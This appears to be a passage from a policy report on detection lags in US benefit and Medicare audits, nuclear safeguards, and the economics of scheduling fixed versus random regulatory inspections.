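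BAM samples weeks of payment, so a claimant's chance of review grows with every week on benefits. Suppose a state pays a million weeks of benefits a year and reviews 480 of them. A claimant who hides a job for 26 weeks would have about a 1.2% chance of having one of those weeks reviewed.

#### How long the reviews take

The Department of Labor expects a state to finish 95% of its paid-claim cases within 90 days of the end of the sampled week, and 98% within 120 days of the end of the reporting year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). An attachment to the letter includes a specimen report to show states the format, so its figure of 83.7% of cases meeting the 90-day limit in a state called "ZZ" is not a real result.

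The real national completion rates are better, though slightly short of 98%. States had finished 97.79% of the paid-claim cases from the year to June 2024 by 28 October 2024, and 96.82% of the previous year's by 30 October 2023. These rates don't measure how many cases missed the 90-day limit, because a payment sampled in July 2023 could have taken 15 months to review and still have counted as complete.

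Audits show that some states miss the deadlines. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Status of Audit Resolution* (2023) records a finding that the state's employment department had not done its BAM reviews on time, and the 2024 edition records the same finding for the following audit year. The department blamed staff turnover, long training and the unusual skills the work needs.

ProcurementExpress' *Finding 39923 (2022-006)* (2023) reproduces a 2022 audit of a state that, judging by its other federal grants, was Hawaii. The state had missed the minimum number of cases and the deadlines, including one to finish 70% of paid claims within 60 days. Officials cited a staff shortage and the surge of claims during the pandemic. ProcurementExpress' *Finding 540511 (2024-007)* reports that in 2024 auditors again found too few paid-claim reviews at an agency abbreviated DLIR, the initials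 of Hawaii's labour department.

The Department of Labor also suspended BAM for a time during the pandemic to relieve state staff who were struggling to process claims. Its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, criticised the suspension. Even when BAM is running, its sample excludes temporary federal programmes such as the ones Congress created in the pandemic.

#### What late or missing reviews do to the rate

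The BAM rate could be too low if unfinished cases contain more errors than finished ones. Some evidence suggests that difficult cases contain more errors. In the year to June 2023, investigators found errors in 25% of the cases where the claimant did not answer their questions, compared with 14% where the claimant did. Failing to answer can itself affect a claimant's eligibility, which may explain part of the gap.

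Even so, the effect on the national figure is small. If the roughly 3% of cases left unfinished that year had errors as often as the cases without an answer, the share of all cases with an error would rise from 16.1% to 16.4%. In a state that left 15% of its cases unfinished, the share would rise by about 1.3 points under the same assumption.

Delay can also lower the overpayment rate because some states have finality rules, which eventually bar the agency from changing a decision. When an investigator finds an error that these rules protect, BAM codes the payment as "technically proper" and leaves it out of the rate. A state that takes too long to discover a mistaken payment may therefore be unable to recover the money and may not have to count the error.

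Some states must issue a formal warning before denying benefits to a claimant who has not looked for work. The main overpayment rate leaves out the payments that led to those warnings, but the department calculates a second rate that includes them.

#### When the result arrives

The latest full reporting year ran from July 2024 to June 2025. The department stopped accepting cases for it on 21 November 2025 and planned to settle any differences with the states by 19 December. By then, a payment from the first week of the year was about 17 months old and one from the last week was a little under six. The previous year's cut-off came in late October, about a month earlier in the cycle.

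A state can use the weekly samples to follow its own results through the year instead of waiting for the annual figure. With the test used earlier for SNAP, it would need 253 reviews to have an 80% chance of noticing that its error rate had risen from 10% to 15%. At nine cases a week, most states would take a little over six months to sample that many, and the smallest states would take more than eight. The last reviews can take up to 90 more days, so even a state that checks its results every week could take nine months or more to notice the increase.

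The Department of Labor considers an improper payment rate of 10% or less acceptable. States that miss its performance levels must normally file a corrective action plan.

### Medicaid

Medicaid has the longest lag, because its review programme, Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM), measures each state only once every three years. CMS combines results from three groups of states, reviewed in different years, into one national rate. The estimate it reported in late 2024 covers payments from July 2020 to June 2023, so the newest payments were already about 16 months old and the oldest were more than four years old.

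Combining three years also makes a change look smaller at first. Suppose the error rate rose from 6% to 9% in every state on 1 July 2022, and each group of states accounts for a third of the spending. The 2024 estimate would include payments made after the rise for only one group, so the national rate would be 7%. It would reach 8% in the 2025 estimate and 9% in the 2026 estimate, more than four years after the rise.

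Individual states can go just as long without a new result. If a state's payments from July 2020 to June 2021 went into the 2024 estimate, its next review would cover payments from July 2023 to June 2024 and first enter the 2025 estimate. A sharp increase in its errors in July 2021 would not appear in PERM results for more than four years, though state or federal auditors might notice it sooner by other means.

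The 2024 estimate is also a limited guide to current performance. Until the end of March 2023, federal pandemic law required states that accepted extra Medicaid money to keep most people enrolled, even if they no longer qualified. This requirement applied in 33 of the 36 months the estimate covers. Paying for someone whose income had risen was generally proper under those rules, so the rate is weak evidence of how well states would judge eligibility once they resumed regular checks.

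#### The dispute over what the rate shows

CMS and its critics at Paragon, Medrano and Blase, agree that the improper payment rate does not measure fraud, but CMS presents this as reassurance and they present it as a criticism. Missing documents account for 77% of improper payments, so a reported rate of 6% would consist of roughly 4.6 percentage points for missing documents and 1.4 for everything else. The share of spending that was actually improper could then be anywhere from 1.4%, if every undocumented payment was legitimate, to 6%, if none was.

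CMS could narrow this range by pursuing the missing documents. That would help it answer criticism about careless record-keeping, but it would show little about how much fraud there is, because a dishonest provider can submit a complete and convincing file for a service that never took place. Detecting that kind of fraud requires checking with the patient or investigating the provider.

Because of this lag, the rate is weak evidence about current performance. A governor who cited the 2024 figure as proof that the state's Medicaid programme was now following the rules would have been relying on payments up to four years old. Critics who blamed a current official for a high rate could also easily be blaming them for a predecessor's work.

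### The three programmes compared

The age of SNAP's 2025 rates in this table is measured at the June 2026 deadline. The age of the unemployment insurance figures, which cover the year to June 2025, is measured at the point when the department settled them with the states. The Medicaid age is for the 2024 estimate.

| | SNAP | Unemployment insurance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 1,000 households per state a year, drawn monthly | 360 or 480 paid claims per state a year, drawn weekly | About a third of the states each year |
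| Time allowed for a review | At least 115 days from the end of the sample month | 90 days from the end of the sampled week for 95% of cases | About 16 months from the newest payment to the published rate, for all stages together |
| Age of the oldest case at the result | 20 months | 17 months | More than 4 years |
| Age of the newest case at the result | 9 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| What follows | Liability after two years of high rates, and cost sharing from October 2027 | A state corrective action plan if the rate is above 10% | A federal plan to reduce errors, with yearly targets |

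The gap between the oldest and newest cases is 11 months in SNAP and unemployment insurance and about three years in Medicaid, because of the length of the period each estimate covers. Faster reviews could shorten only the wait after that period ends. For Medicaid, measuring every state every year would do far more to keep the evidence current than faster reviews would.

States can act on individual findings long before the official error rates are published. SNAP rules require a state to correct each case that its reviewers find to be in error, which it can do more than a year before the official rate comes out. In unemployment insurance, an investigator's finding can lead the state to demand repayment. For claimants in the sample, the relevant lag is the few months a review takes plus the time the error had already lasted.

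Most claimants with an error are not in the sample. SNAP serves more than 40 million people a month, so assuming two people per household, states review roughly one household in 400 each year, the same fraction as in Ruth's state. Even if USDA published its error rates the day after the last review, it would not find the errors in the households that were not reviewed.

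## When reviews fall years behind

States usually finish reviewing a sampled SNAP household within four months, but insurers in Medicare Advantage have waited more than ten years for audit results. Under this programme, private insurers provide Medicare benefits (public health cover, mainly for people over 65) to about 35 million Americans. CMS pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, with more for sicker members. It relies on diagnoses the insurer reports and does not validate them before paying, though it acknowledges that insurers have an incentive to report too many.

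The main check comes after payment, when CMS compares a sample of the diagnoses with patients' medical records. It calls this risk adjustment data validation, or RADV.

### What the audits check

CMS runs a national review and a set of contract audits. The national review estimates the whole programme's error rate each year. GAO's *Program Integrity* (2026) puts the estimate for fiscal year 2025 at $23.7 billion, or 6.1% of payments, and KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* gives $23.9 billion, or 5.7%, for 2026. The contract audits look for overpayments to particular insurers so that CMS can recover the money.

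Only the contract audits have fallen far behind. For the national review of 2008 payments, CMS notified insurers, collected the records and reviewed them between December 2009 and July 2010, according to GAO's *Medicare Advantage* (2016). The same steps took more than four years in the contract audits of 2007 payments. CMS has therefore known roughly how much it was overpaying long before it could identify which insurers owed the money.

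For the contract audits of 2011 payments, CMS selected 30 contracts, about 5% of the total, and up to 201 members from each. Insurers could send up to five medical records to support each diagnosis. If a reviewer found that the records did not support the diagnosis, a second reviewer examined the case. CMS then planned to extrapolate by applying the sample's error rate to everyone the contract covered.

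Extrapolation can greatly increase what an insurer owes. Suppose a contract has 45,000 members, and the 201 in the sample show an average overpayment of $500 each, with a standard error of $120. Without extrapolation, CMS can recover about $100,000. Under the 2011 method, CMS would take the lower limit of a 99% confidence interval, which is $500 − 2.576 × $120, or about $191, and multiply it by 45,000. The insurer would then owe about $8.6 million, before a further deduction that insurers and CMS have disputed for years.

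That deduction is the fee-for-service adjuster. CMS sets its payment rates using claims from traditional Medicare, which nobody has checked against medical records to the same standard. Insurers argue that CMS will underpay them if it holds them to a stricter standard than the claims used to set the rates. The adjuster would subtract the errors that the stricter check would probably have found in traditional Medicare.

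### Where each year's audit stands

CMS told insurers in November 2008 that it would audit their 2007 payments. By 2016, it had recovered about $14 million from those audits. GAO estimated that year that CMS had spent about $117 million on both kinds of review since 2010. In May 2025, CMS still described the 2007 audit as its last significant recovery. By then it had finished the audits for 2011 to 2013 and found overpayments of 5% to 8%.

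CMS announced in the same month that it would complete the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. It said it would audit about 550 contracts a year instead of about 60, and increase its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000.

CMS planned to start the audits for 2020 to 2024 in autumn 2025 but missed that date, partly because of a government shutdown. In December it decided to spread the starts over the following year, and a revised schedule followed in January 2026.

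In September 2025, a federal court vacated a 2023 rule that let CMS extrapolate from payment year 2018 onward without the adjuster. Humana, a large insurer, had brought the case, and the court objected to the procedure CMS had followed in making the rule. On appeal, the government argued in the *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026) that its original proposal had given insurers enough notice of the final version.

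In November 2026, CMS proposed essentially the same provisions again, as Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) explains, with comments due by 19 January 2027. CMS estimates that its proposed audit changes would bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Insurers therefore have good reason to contest the rule again, and Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) predicts disputes that may delay the audits further.

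The table combines the two GAO reports, dated CMS announcements and Legal 500's account of the situation in late November 2026. The last column shows the time elapsed since the end of the payment year.

| Payment year | Contract audits began | Position in late November 2026 | Time to results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | November 2008 | Record review finished in March 2013 | 5 years |
| 2008–2010 | No contract audits | – | – |
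| 2011 | November 2013 | Results issued by January 2025 | 13 years |
| 2012 and 2013 | From fiscal year 2015 | Results issued by mid-2025 | 11 to 12 years |
| 2014 and 2015 | By May 2021 | Results published in March 2026 | 10 to 11 years |
| 2016 and 2017 | No entry in CMS's announcements | – | – |
| 2018 | November 2024 | First results expected by the end of 2026 | About 8 years |
| 2019 | June 2025 | First results expected by the end of 2026 | About 7 years |
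| 2020 | March 2026 | Under way | – |
| 2021 | May 2026 | Under way | – |
| 2022 | Scheduled for January 2027 | Not begun | – |
| 2023 and 2024 | By late November 2026 | Under way | – |
| 2025 | On CMS's schedule | Not begun | – |

Some of the delay is unavoidable because insurers may correct the diagnoses they report until a deadline that falls no earlier than 31 January after the payment year, and CMS does not treat a payment as improper before then. This accounts for a month or more of a lag that has lasted up to 13 years.

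### Why the audits took so long

Reading the medical records took up very little of the eight-year wait in the audit of payment year 2018. CMS began the audit almost six years after the payment year ended, and its reviewers finished the records in less than seven months. Working twice as fast would have saved three or four months.

The results were also delayed after the reviewers had finished. CMS had completed the record review by September 2025 and told GAO that insurers would have the results by March 2026, but it now expects to begin issuing them by the end of the year. The court's decision may explain part of this delay, since CMS cannot determine what an insurer owes until it knows whether it may extrapolate.

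In 2016, GAO found delays at almost every stage of the audits. CMS told insurers which contracts it would audit, then waited three months to tell them which patients. Its system for uploading medical records often failed, and CMS suspended it for eight months. Insurers submitted nearly all the records for the 2007 audit within 16 weeks, but submitting them for the 2011 audit took more than a year. Another Medicare system was already transferring hundreds of thousands of records a year, but CMS said it had not used that system mainly because reviewers couldn't also examine the records in it.

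CMS had also set no time limit for reviewing the records, and the review for the 2007 audit took three years. Contractors who check claims in traditional Medicare generally have 60 days. CMS officials later told GAO that a fixed number of days would not be prudent, because they could not predict when large batches of records would arrive. Allowing extensions in busy periods could address that problem, so it is a weak reason to have no limit.

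GAO criticized how CMS chose contracts to audit. That choice affects which insurers CMS catches and how soon it reaches the worst ones. CMS ranked contracts by how quickly their members appeared to be getting sicker, but the ranking barely separated the highest group from the middle one. In the 2007 audits, reviewers rejected 36.0% of diagnoses in the highest-ranked group and 35.7% in the middle group. Only one of the ten contracts with the worst results in 2007 was in the 2011 audit. CMS has since adopted a model that uses past audit results to predict overpayments, and GAO considers its recommendation on contract selection met.

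#### Appeals

Insurers disputed 624 of the 14,388 diagnoses in the 2007 audit, or 4.3%. CMS finished deciding those disputes in July 2014. By September 2015, almost seven years after the audit began, a hearing officer had resolved 377 of the resulting appeals. CMS cannot collect an extrapolated sum until the insurer has exhausted its appeals, so a few disputed diagnoses can delay the collection of millions of dollars.

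In 2016, CMS planned to let insurers challenge the record review and the payment calculation at the same time. Under a 2024 rule, they must finish any appeal over the records before they can appeal the calculation. Officials expect this to make appeals faster, presumably because settling the records first will make some later appeals unnecessary. But the rule sets no deadline for deciding a first-level appeal, and GAO's recommendation that CMS set one was still open in December 2025.

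#### The missing plan

By 2026, CMS had fixed some of the practical problems. It used automation to take in medical records, and cut the record review from 18 months to under seven. GAO's main complaint in July was that CMS had no detailed plan for clearing the rest of the backlog, one that set out costs, staffing and a date for each stage.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation. It said that it had an expedited schedule and was using artificial intelligence and more medical coders. GAO responded that it had seen no documents showing how these measures would get the work done on time. The 2018 results support GAO's concern, since CMS had predicted that the entire audit would take about a year and it has now taken two.

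Insurers' associations object to the faster schedule for other reasons. They told GAO that overlapping audits would force insurers and doctors to handle many requests at once, possibly at the expense of patient care. They also said old records can be hard to obtain because practices have moved, merged or closed.

The complaint about old records matters because CMS counts a diagnosis as unsupported when the insurer can't produce a valid record for it. A long delay could raise the measured error rate even if every diagnosis was correct. CMS has given insurers more time to submit records, which helps them but may slow the audits further. Its November 2026 proposal would excuse missing records in cases of documented hardship, but a doctor's routine failure to respond would not qualify.

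### The arithmetic of a backlog

If *a* cases arrive each year and the regulator closes only *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* cases a year. When the regulator takes cases in order of arrival, a new case waits about *B*/*c* years, where *B* is the number already waiting. The wait therefore grows by (*a* − *c*)/*c* years every year.

Suppose 500 cases arrive each year and the regulator closes 400, starting with no backlog.

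| After | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 3 months |
| 4 years | 400 | 1 year |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 2.5 years |

If the regulator then hires enough staff to close 500 cases a year, the backlog stays at 1,000 cases, and each new case waits two years. To shrink the backlog, the regulator has to close more cases than arrive. Clearing it takes *B*/(*c* − *a*) years, which is ten years at 600 closures a year and two years at 1,000.

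The same rule shows how ambitious the May 2025 plan was. At about 550 contracts a year, the six payment years from 2019 to 2024 require about 3,300 audits. At the old rate of 60 a year, CMS would have needed 55 years to finish them, and each new payment year adds another 550. To clear the backlog in two years while keeping up with new cases, CMS would have to complete about 2,200 audits a year.

Faster reviews help with the backlog only if they let the regulator close more cases. If CMS cuts a review from 18 months to seven but starts the same number each year, every insurer gets its result 11 months sooner, but the backlog keeps growing as before. If reviewers use the saved time to take on more contracts, the wait can shrink every year.

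Smaller samples, which CMS's November 2026 proposal would allow, would also let it finish more audits. But CMS would recover less from each audit if it kept basing recoveries on the lower limit of a 99% confidence interval. In the earlier example, halving the sample would raise the standard error from $120 to about $170 and cut the recovery from $8.6 million to $2.8 million, even though the insurer's overpayments were the same.

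A regulator can also shorten its queue by dropping cases. CMS ran no contract audits for 2008 to 2010, and its announcements skip 2016 and 2017. Auditing those years too would probably have delayed the later audits even more. But any overpayments in those years will stay undetected unless someone finds them another way.

The order of review also affects how long detection takes. CMS scheduled its audits for 2024 to begin in August 2026, followed by those for 2023 in November and 2022 in January 2027. When the newest year is reviewed first, records are easier to find and insurers learn of a problem while they may still be repeating it, but the older cases wait longer.

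CMS sometimes learns of overpayments much sooner from those responsible for them than from its own audits. In December 2024, 15 months before CMS began its audits for 2020, a Florida medical group called The Villages Health System disclosed that it had submitted invalid diagnoses from 2020 to 2024. The group agreed to pay $541.5 million, according to the National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*, but it had already filed for bankruptcy, partly because it could not afford the repayments it expected to owe for those five years.

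Government auditors outside CMS can also find overpayments before CMS does. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the HHS inspector general found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years.

### Pandemic relief in the United States

The Medicare Advantage backlog built up over many years, but a backlog can form in weeks when a government pays huge numbers of new claims before checking them. In March 2020, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. Claimants certified their own eligibility and could at first draw the minimum benefit without proving they had worked. Congress tightened the rules at the end of December 2020.

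The weekly samples for Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) left out Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which ended in September 2021. The Department of Labor published an improper payment rate of 35.9% for the programme in August 2023, too late to change how states paid the claims. A month later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that fraud across all unemployment programmes during the pandemic had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

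Relief loans to small businesses also relied heavily on what applicants certified about themselves. Three years after the lending began, the Small Business Administration, which ran the loans, and its inspector general still disagreed widely about the amount of fraud. In June 2023, the inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers, while the agency put likely fraud at about $36 billion.

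In August 2022 Congress extended the period for prosecuting fraud in the main loan programmes to ten years. This makes late detection more useful, though the borrower may already have spent the money.

The government had good reason to pay quickly, since many people had suddenly lost their income. But it could have reviewed a small random sample from the first weeks without delaying anyone else's payment. With an error rate near 36%, even 100 thorough reviews would almost certainly have revealed a serious problem.

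### Research tax relief in the United Kingdom

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), had a similar problem with tax relief for research and development. Companies decide which of their projects count as research and claim the relief in their tax returns. HMRC paid most claims without a detailed check.

HMRC first estimated error and fraud in the relief at £336 million for 2020–21. In July 2023, after opening enquiries into a random sample of claims, it raised the estimate for the same year to £1.13 billion, or 16.7% of the relief. The rate was about 24% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. The estimate rose because HMRC had no random enquiries to draw on when it made the first one.

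The new figure came out more than two years after the end of the year it covered. HMRC normally has 12 months from receiving a return to open an enquiry, so that period had already passed for many of the claims behind the estimate. HMRC could still pursue some of them, but only under stricter legal conditions.

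## Choosing how often, when and whom to review

The 12-month limit on HMRC's enquiries keeps companies from being uncertain about their tax indefinitely, but it is unrelated to how quickly a wrong claim does harm. A regulator that wants to find violations in time to prevent harm has to set a detection deadline based on how quickly the harm occurs, then schedule reviews to meet it.

Nuclear safeguards are the best-developed example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. States declare what material they hold and where, and inspectors verify the declarations.

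### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

A state that diverts nuclear material still has to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA calls the time this takes the conversion time, and uses it to decide how soon it needs to detect a diversion. The table lists the conversion times estimated in the IAEA's current glossary alongside its traditional timeliness goals.

| Material diverted | Conversion time | Traditional goal for detection |
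|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are for the worst case, in which the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The times leave out transporting the material and assembling the device, so inspectors have slightly longer than the table shows.

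The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The one-month detection goal for plutonium metal is too long to meet that principle. If inspectors came every 30 days, a state that took the metal the day after a visit could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the next visit. If it took the metal on a random day, inspectors would have only a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten days.

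#### How inspections serve the deadline

The frequency of routine inspections depends on the timeliness goal for the material at the site. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may also make some routine inspections without notice, on randomly chosen dates.

Random visits work best when the operator has already reported its figures. At plants that make reactor fuel, the operator sends the IAEA "mailbox declarations" of its operations in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator can't adjust its figures to suit a visit because it filed them before it knew the visit was coming. Surprise also makes it harder for two plants to move the same material between them so that inspectors count it twice.

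The IAEA had arrangements for short-notice inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states and for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states, according to a report to its board (IAEA, 2014).

Inspectors rarely measure everything on a visit. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Suppose a store holds *N* containers of equal size, and a state would have to tamper with at least *m* of them to obtain that much. If the agency will accept a probability β of missing them all, it checks

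*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*m*))

containers, rounded up. In a store of 400 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, *m* is 4. Inspectors would check 176 containers for a 90% chance of selecting at least one bad one, 64 for a 50% chance, and 22 for a 20% chance. The agency commonly uses these three levels.

More frequent visits can make up for smaller samples. Three monthly visits, each checking a fresh sample of 64 containers, would have an 87.5% chance of selecting a bad container by the end of the third visit, using 192 checks in total. A single visit after three months with 176 checks does about as well, but the monthly visits give the agency a 50% chance of selecting one in the first month.

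#### Different deadlines for different states

The IAEA now sets the frequency and intensity of inspections state by state. A target can be, for example, a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The IAEA puts more effort into monitoring the routes to a weapon that a state could most easily follow, and material close to weapons-usable form. These plans are internal documents, so outsiders can't compare the deadlines with the conversion times.

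The IAEA can accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. A state that diverted fuel would still have to process it, and the agency has some assurance that no secret plant exists to do so. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the agency wrongly concluded that a state had no secret plant, its inspection schedule there would also be too slow.

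The IAEA has not always met its timeliness goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met them at 85% of the facilities holding plutonium, high-enriched uranium or similar material, and partly met them at another 7%.

### Fixed and random dates

Suppose a regulator can review each firm once a year on average, and its reviews never miss a violation. It could review every firm on the same date each year, choose a new random date within each calendar year, or select firms at random throughout the year so that each firm has the same chance of review every day. If a violation starts at a random moment and continues until someone finds it, the three schedules compare as follows.

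| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of waiting more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date each year | 6 months | 12 months | 0% |
| One random date in each calendar year | 7 months | 24 months | 17% |
| Equal chance every day, averaging one visit a year | 12 months | No limit | 37% |

Reviews every *T* months give an average wait of *T*/2 and a maximum of *T*. If reviews are equally likely every day and happen once every *T* months on average, the average wait is *T* and the chance of waiting longer than *x* months is *e*^(−*x*/*T*). When *T* is 12, a firm that has already gone a year without a visit still faces an average wait of another year, because the chance of a visit doesn't depend on when the last one was. To catch 95% of violations within a year, the regulator would need an average of three random visits a year instead of a single fixed visit.

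Fixed review dates are therefore clearly the better choice if violators don't plan around them. A broken filter or an unnoticed accounting error, for example, will still be there when the inspector arrives.

Reviews on fixed dates may never catch a firm that can stop violating in time. Suppose reviews are *T* months apart, a violation lasts *L* months, and its evidence survives for another *P* months. A firm that starts just after one review will be clear before the next if *L* + *P* is less than *T*. With yearly reviews, it could dump waste for two months each year indefinitely, provided the traces disappeared less than ten months after it stopped. If visits were instead equally likely every day and still averaged one a year, the regulator would have about a 15% chance of arriving during any one two-month episode.

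Scheduled reviews can work as well as surprise visits when evidence of a violation lasts until the next review. Yearly reviews on a known date will catch the waste dumper if contaminated soil retains the chemical for a year. In its definitions, the IAEA calculates the chance of catching an event from how often it checks and how long evidence remains detectable. A regulator that makes firms keep tamper-resistant records can therefore review them less often, as long as the records capture the violation.

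#### Air pollution on unwatched days

Air monitoring in the United States offers evidence that behaviour changes when monitoring dates are known. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied places where particle pollution monitors ran every sixth day under the Clean Air Act. Because the monitors recorded nothing on the other five days, Zou used satellite measurements of particles over the same areas to compare monitored and unmonitored days.

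Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Weekly patterns in factory activity and traffic are unlikely to explain the difference, because a six-day monitoring cycle falls on each day of the week equally often.

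This kind of timing hides individual episodes and also biases the recorded average. In a hypothetical case where the air is 6% cleaner on the monitored day than on the other five, the recorded average would be about 5% too low. Monitoring on randomly chosen days would remove that bias without more days of measurement, but only if nobody could learn the dates in advance.

### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the basic version, in which a firm chooses whether to comply and a regulator chooses whether to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice.

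The regulator and the firm reach a stable outcome only when each acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Any predictable pair of choices gives one side a reason to change. If the firm always complies, the regulator would rather not pay for inspections. The firm would then rather violate, which makes inspection worthwhile again, and inspection in turn makes compliance worthwhile.

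Suppose a firm gains $20,000 from an undetected violation and pays an $80,000 fine if caught. An inspection costs $5,000 and finds 80% of violations. If the regulator inspects with probability *q*, it catches a violator with probability 0.8*q*, so the firm breaks even when

20,000 × (1 − 0.8*q*) = 80,000 × 0.8*q*

which gives *q* = 25%. The same reasoning from the regulator's side gives a violation rate of 6.25%. At that rate, the fines it collects and the harm it prevents just cover the cost of inspecting.

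A larger fine lets the regulator inspect less. Doubling it to $160,000 lowers the inspection rate to about 14%. The violation rate also falls, to 3.5%, but only because this regulator keeps the fines and so has more reason to inspect. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe an earlier version, by the political scientist George Tsebelis, in which a larger penalty changes how often the authorities inspect but not the violation rate.

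The regulator does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 25% of the time and does so, complying becomes the firm's best choice every time. The regulator must then keep spending money to inspect firms it expects to be compliant, even though it will be tempted to stop. A legal duty to conduct a minimum number of reviews can help it keep its commitment.

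#### When the firm can count the visits

A regulator often has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a year, and a firm can count how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the best plan for inspectors who can catch a violation only in the period when it happens.

If a regulator has three inspections for 12 months, and the penalty equals the gain from one successful violation, it should inspect in the first month with a probability of 22%. The probability for the second month falls to 16% if it inspects in the first, and rises to 24% if it doesn't. The firm can never be sure that a month will go uninspected while any inspections remain. The regulator doesn't need to know about violations it has missed, because the best probabilities depend only on the months and inspections left.

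If the regulator can commit to this plan, the firm complies for as long as inspections remain. After the third visit, it can violate freely until the new year. The schedule with one random date in each calendar year has the same weakness, since a firm visited in February knows it won't be visited again in the remaining ten months. A regulator can avoid this by keeping the total number of visits secret or by varying it, so that a recent visit doesn't rule out another.

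### When each schedule is best

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) combines the two purposes of a review, finding out how a firm is doing and giving it a reason to behave well. In the model, a firm's quality switches between high and low over time, and effort makes high quality more likely. The public sees quality only when the regulator inspects and publishes the result. The firm profits from a good reputation, and the regulator wants it to make full effort at all times.

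If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one usually produces the same result. If it mainly needs to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with a constant chance of a visit. When both purposes matter, the best schedule may combine fixed and random inspections.

Random inspections help because, with fixed dates, a firm's incentive to make an effort is weakest right after a visit. Effort today benefits the firm only if it still affects quality at the next inspection, so its value shrinks as the wait grows. To keep the incentive strong enough right after a visit, a regulator using fixed dates has to shorten the whole interval, which means inspecting more often than it needs to for the rest of the cycle. With a constant chance of a visit, the incentive is the same every day.

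To calculate the saving, let *g* be the yearly rate at which the value of today's effort fades, and τ the time in years to the next inspection. The firm makes a full effort as long as the average of *e*^(−*g*τ) is at least *h*, a threshold that rises with the cost of effort. If inspections have fixed dates, they can be at most ln(1/*h*)/*g* years apart. If they arrive at random at a rate of *a* per year, the average is *a*/(*a* + *g*), so *a* must be at least *gh*/(1 − *h*).

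With *g* at 1 and *h* at 0.5, for example, fixed inspections must be no more than 8.3 months apart, while random ones need to average only one a year. Under the mixed schedule in the table, every firm has six months free of inspection. The regulator then inspects 65% of firms at once and moves the other 35% into a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

| Schedule | Average time between inspections | Inspections a year per 100 firms |
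|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8.3 months | 144 |
| Six months free, then the mixed rule | 10.2 months | 117 |
| Random | 12 months | 100 |

All three schedules give the firm just enough reason to make a full effort. The mixed schedule requires 17 more inspections than the random one, but it lets the regulator avoid visits from which it would learn little.

Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a case for random inspection, because kitchens can clean up quickly before an announced visit. Aircraft maintenance is closer to a case for scheduled inspection, because airlines have strong reasons of their own to keep aircraft safe and a missed fault can be disastrous. US aviation rules require some checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

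Their model leaves out fines, and its inspections always reveal the truth. They expect that adding fines would weaken the case for randomness, because the firm would have another reason to comply.

#### Self-reports and breakdowns

The answer can change when the regulator also wants firms to report their own violations. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), fixed inspection cycles are best, and the regulator suspends them while a firm is reporting itself non-compliant, because a visit would only confirm what the firm has admitted. This doesn't contradict the result of Varas and colleagues, because they assume that the regulator can commit to a schedule in advance and this model assumes that it can't.

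Whether inspections should be fixed or random also depends on the type of work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) finds that inspections at fixed times suit work that mainly brings a success sooner, while inspections at random times suit work that mainly delays a breakdown. Most compliance work, such as maintaining equipment or guarding data, mainly delays breakdowns.

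#### Long gaps and weak regulators

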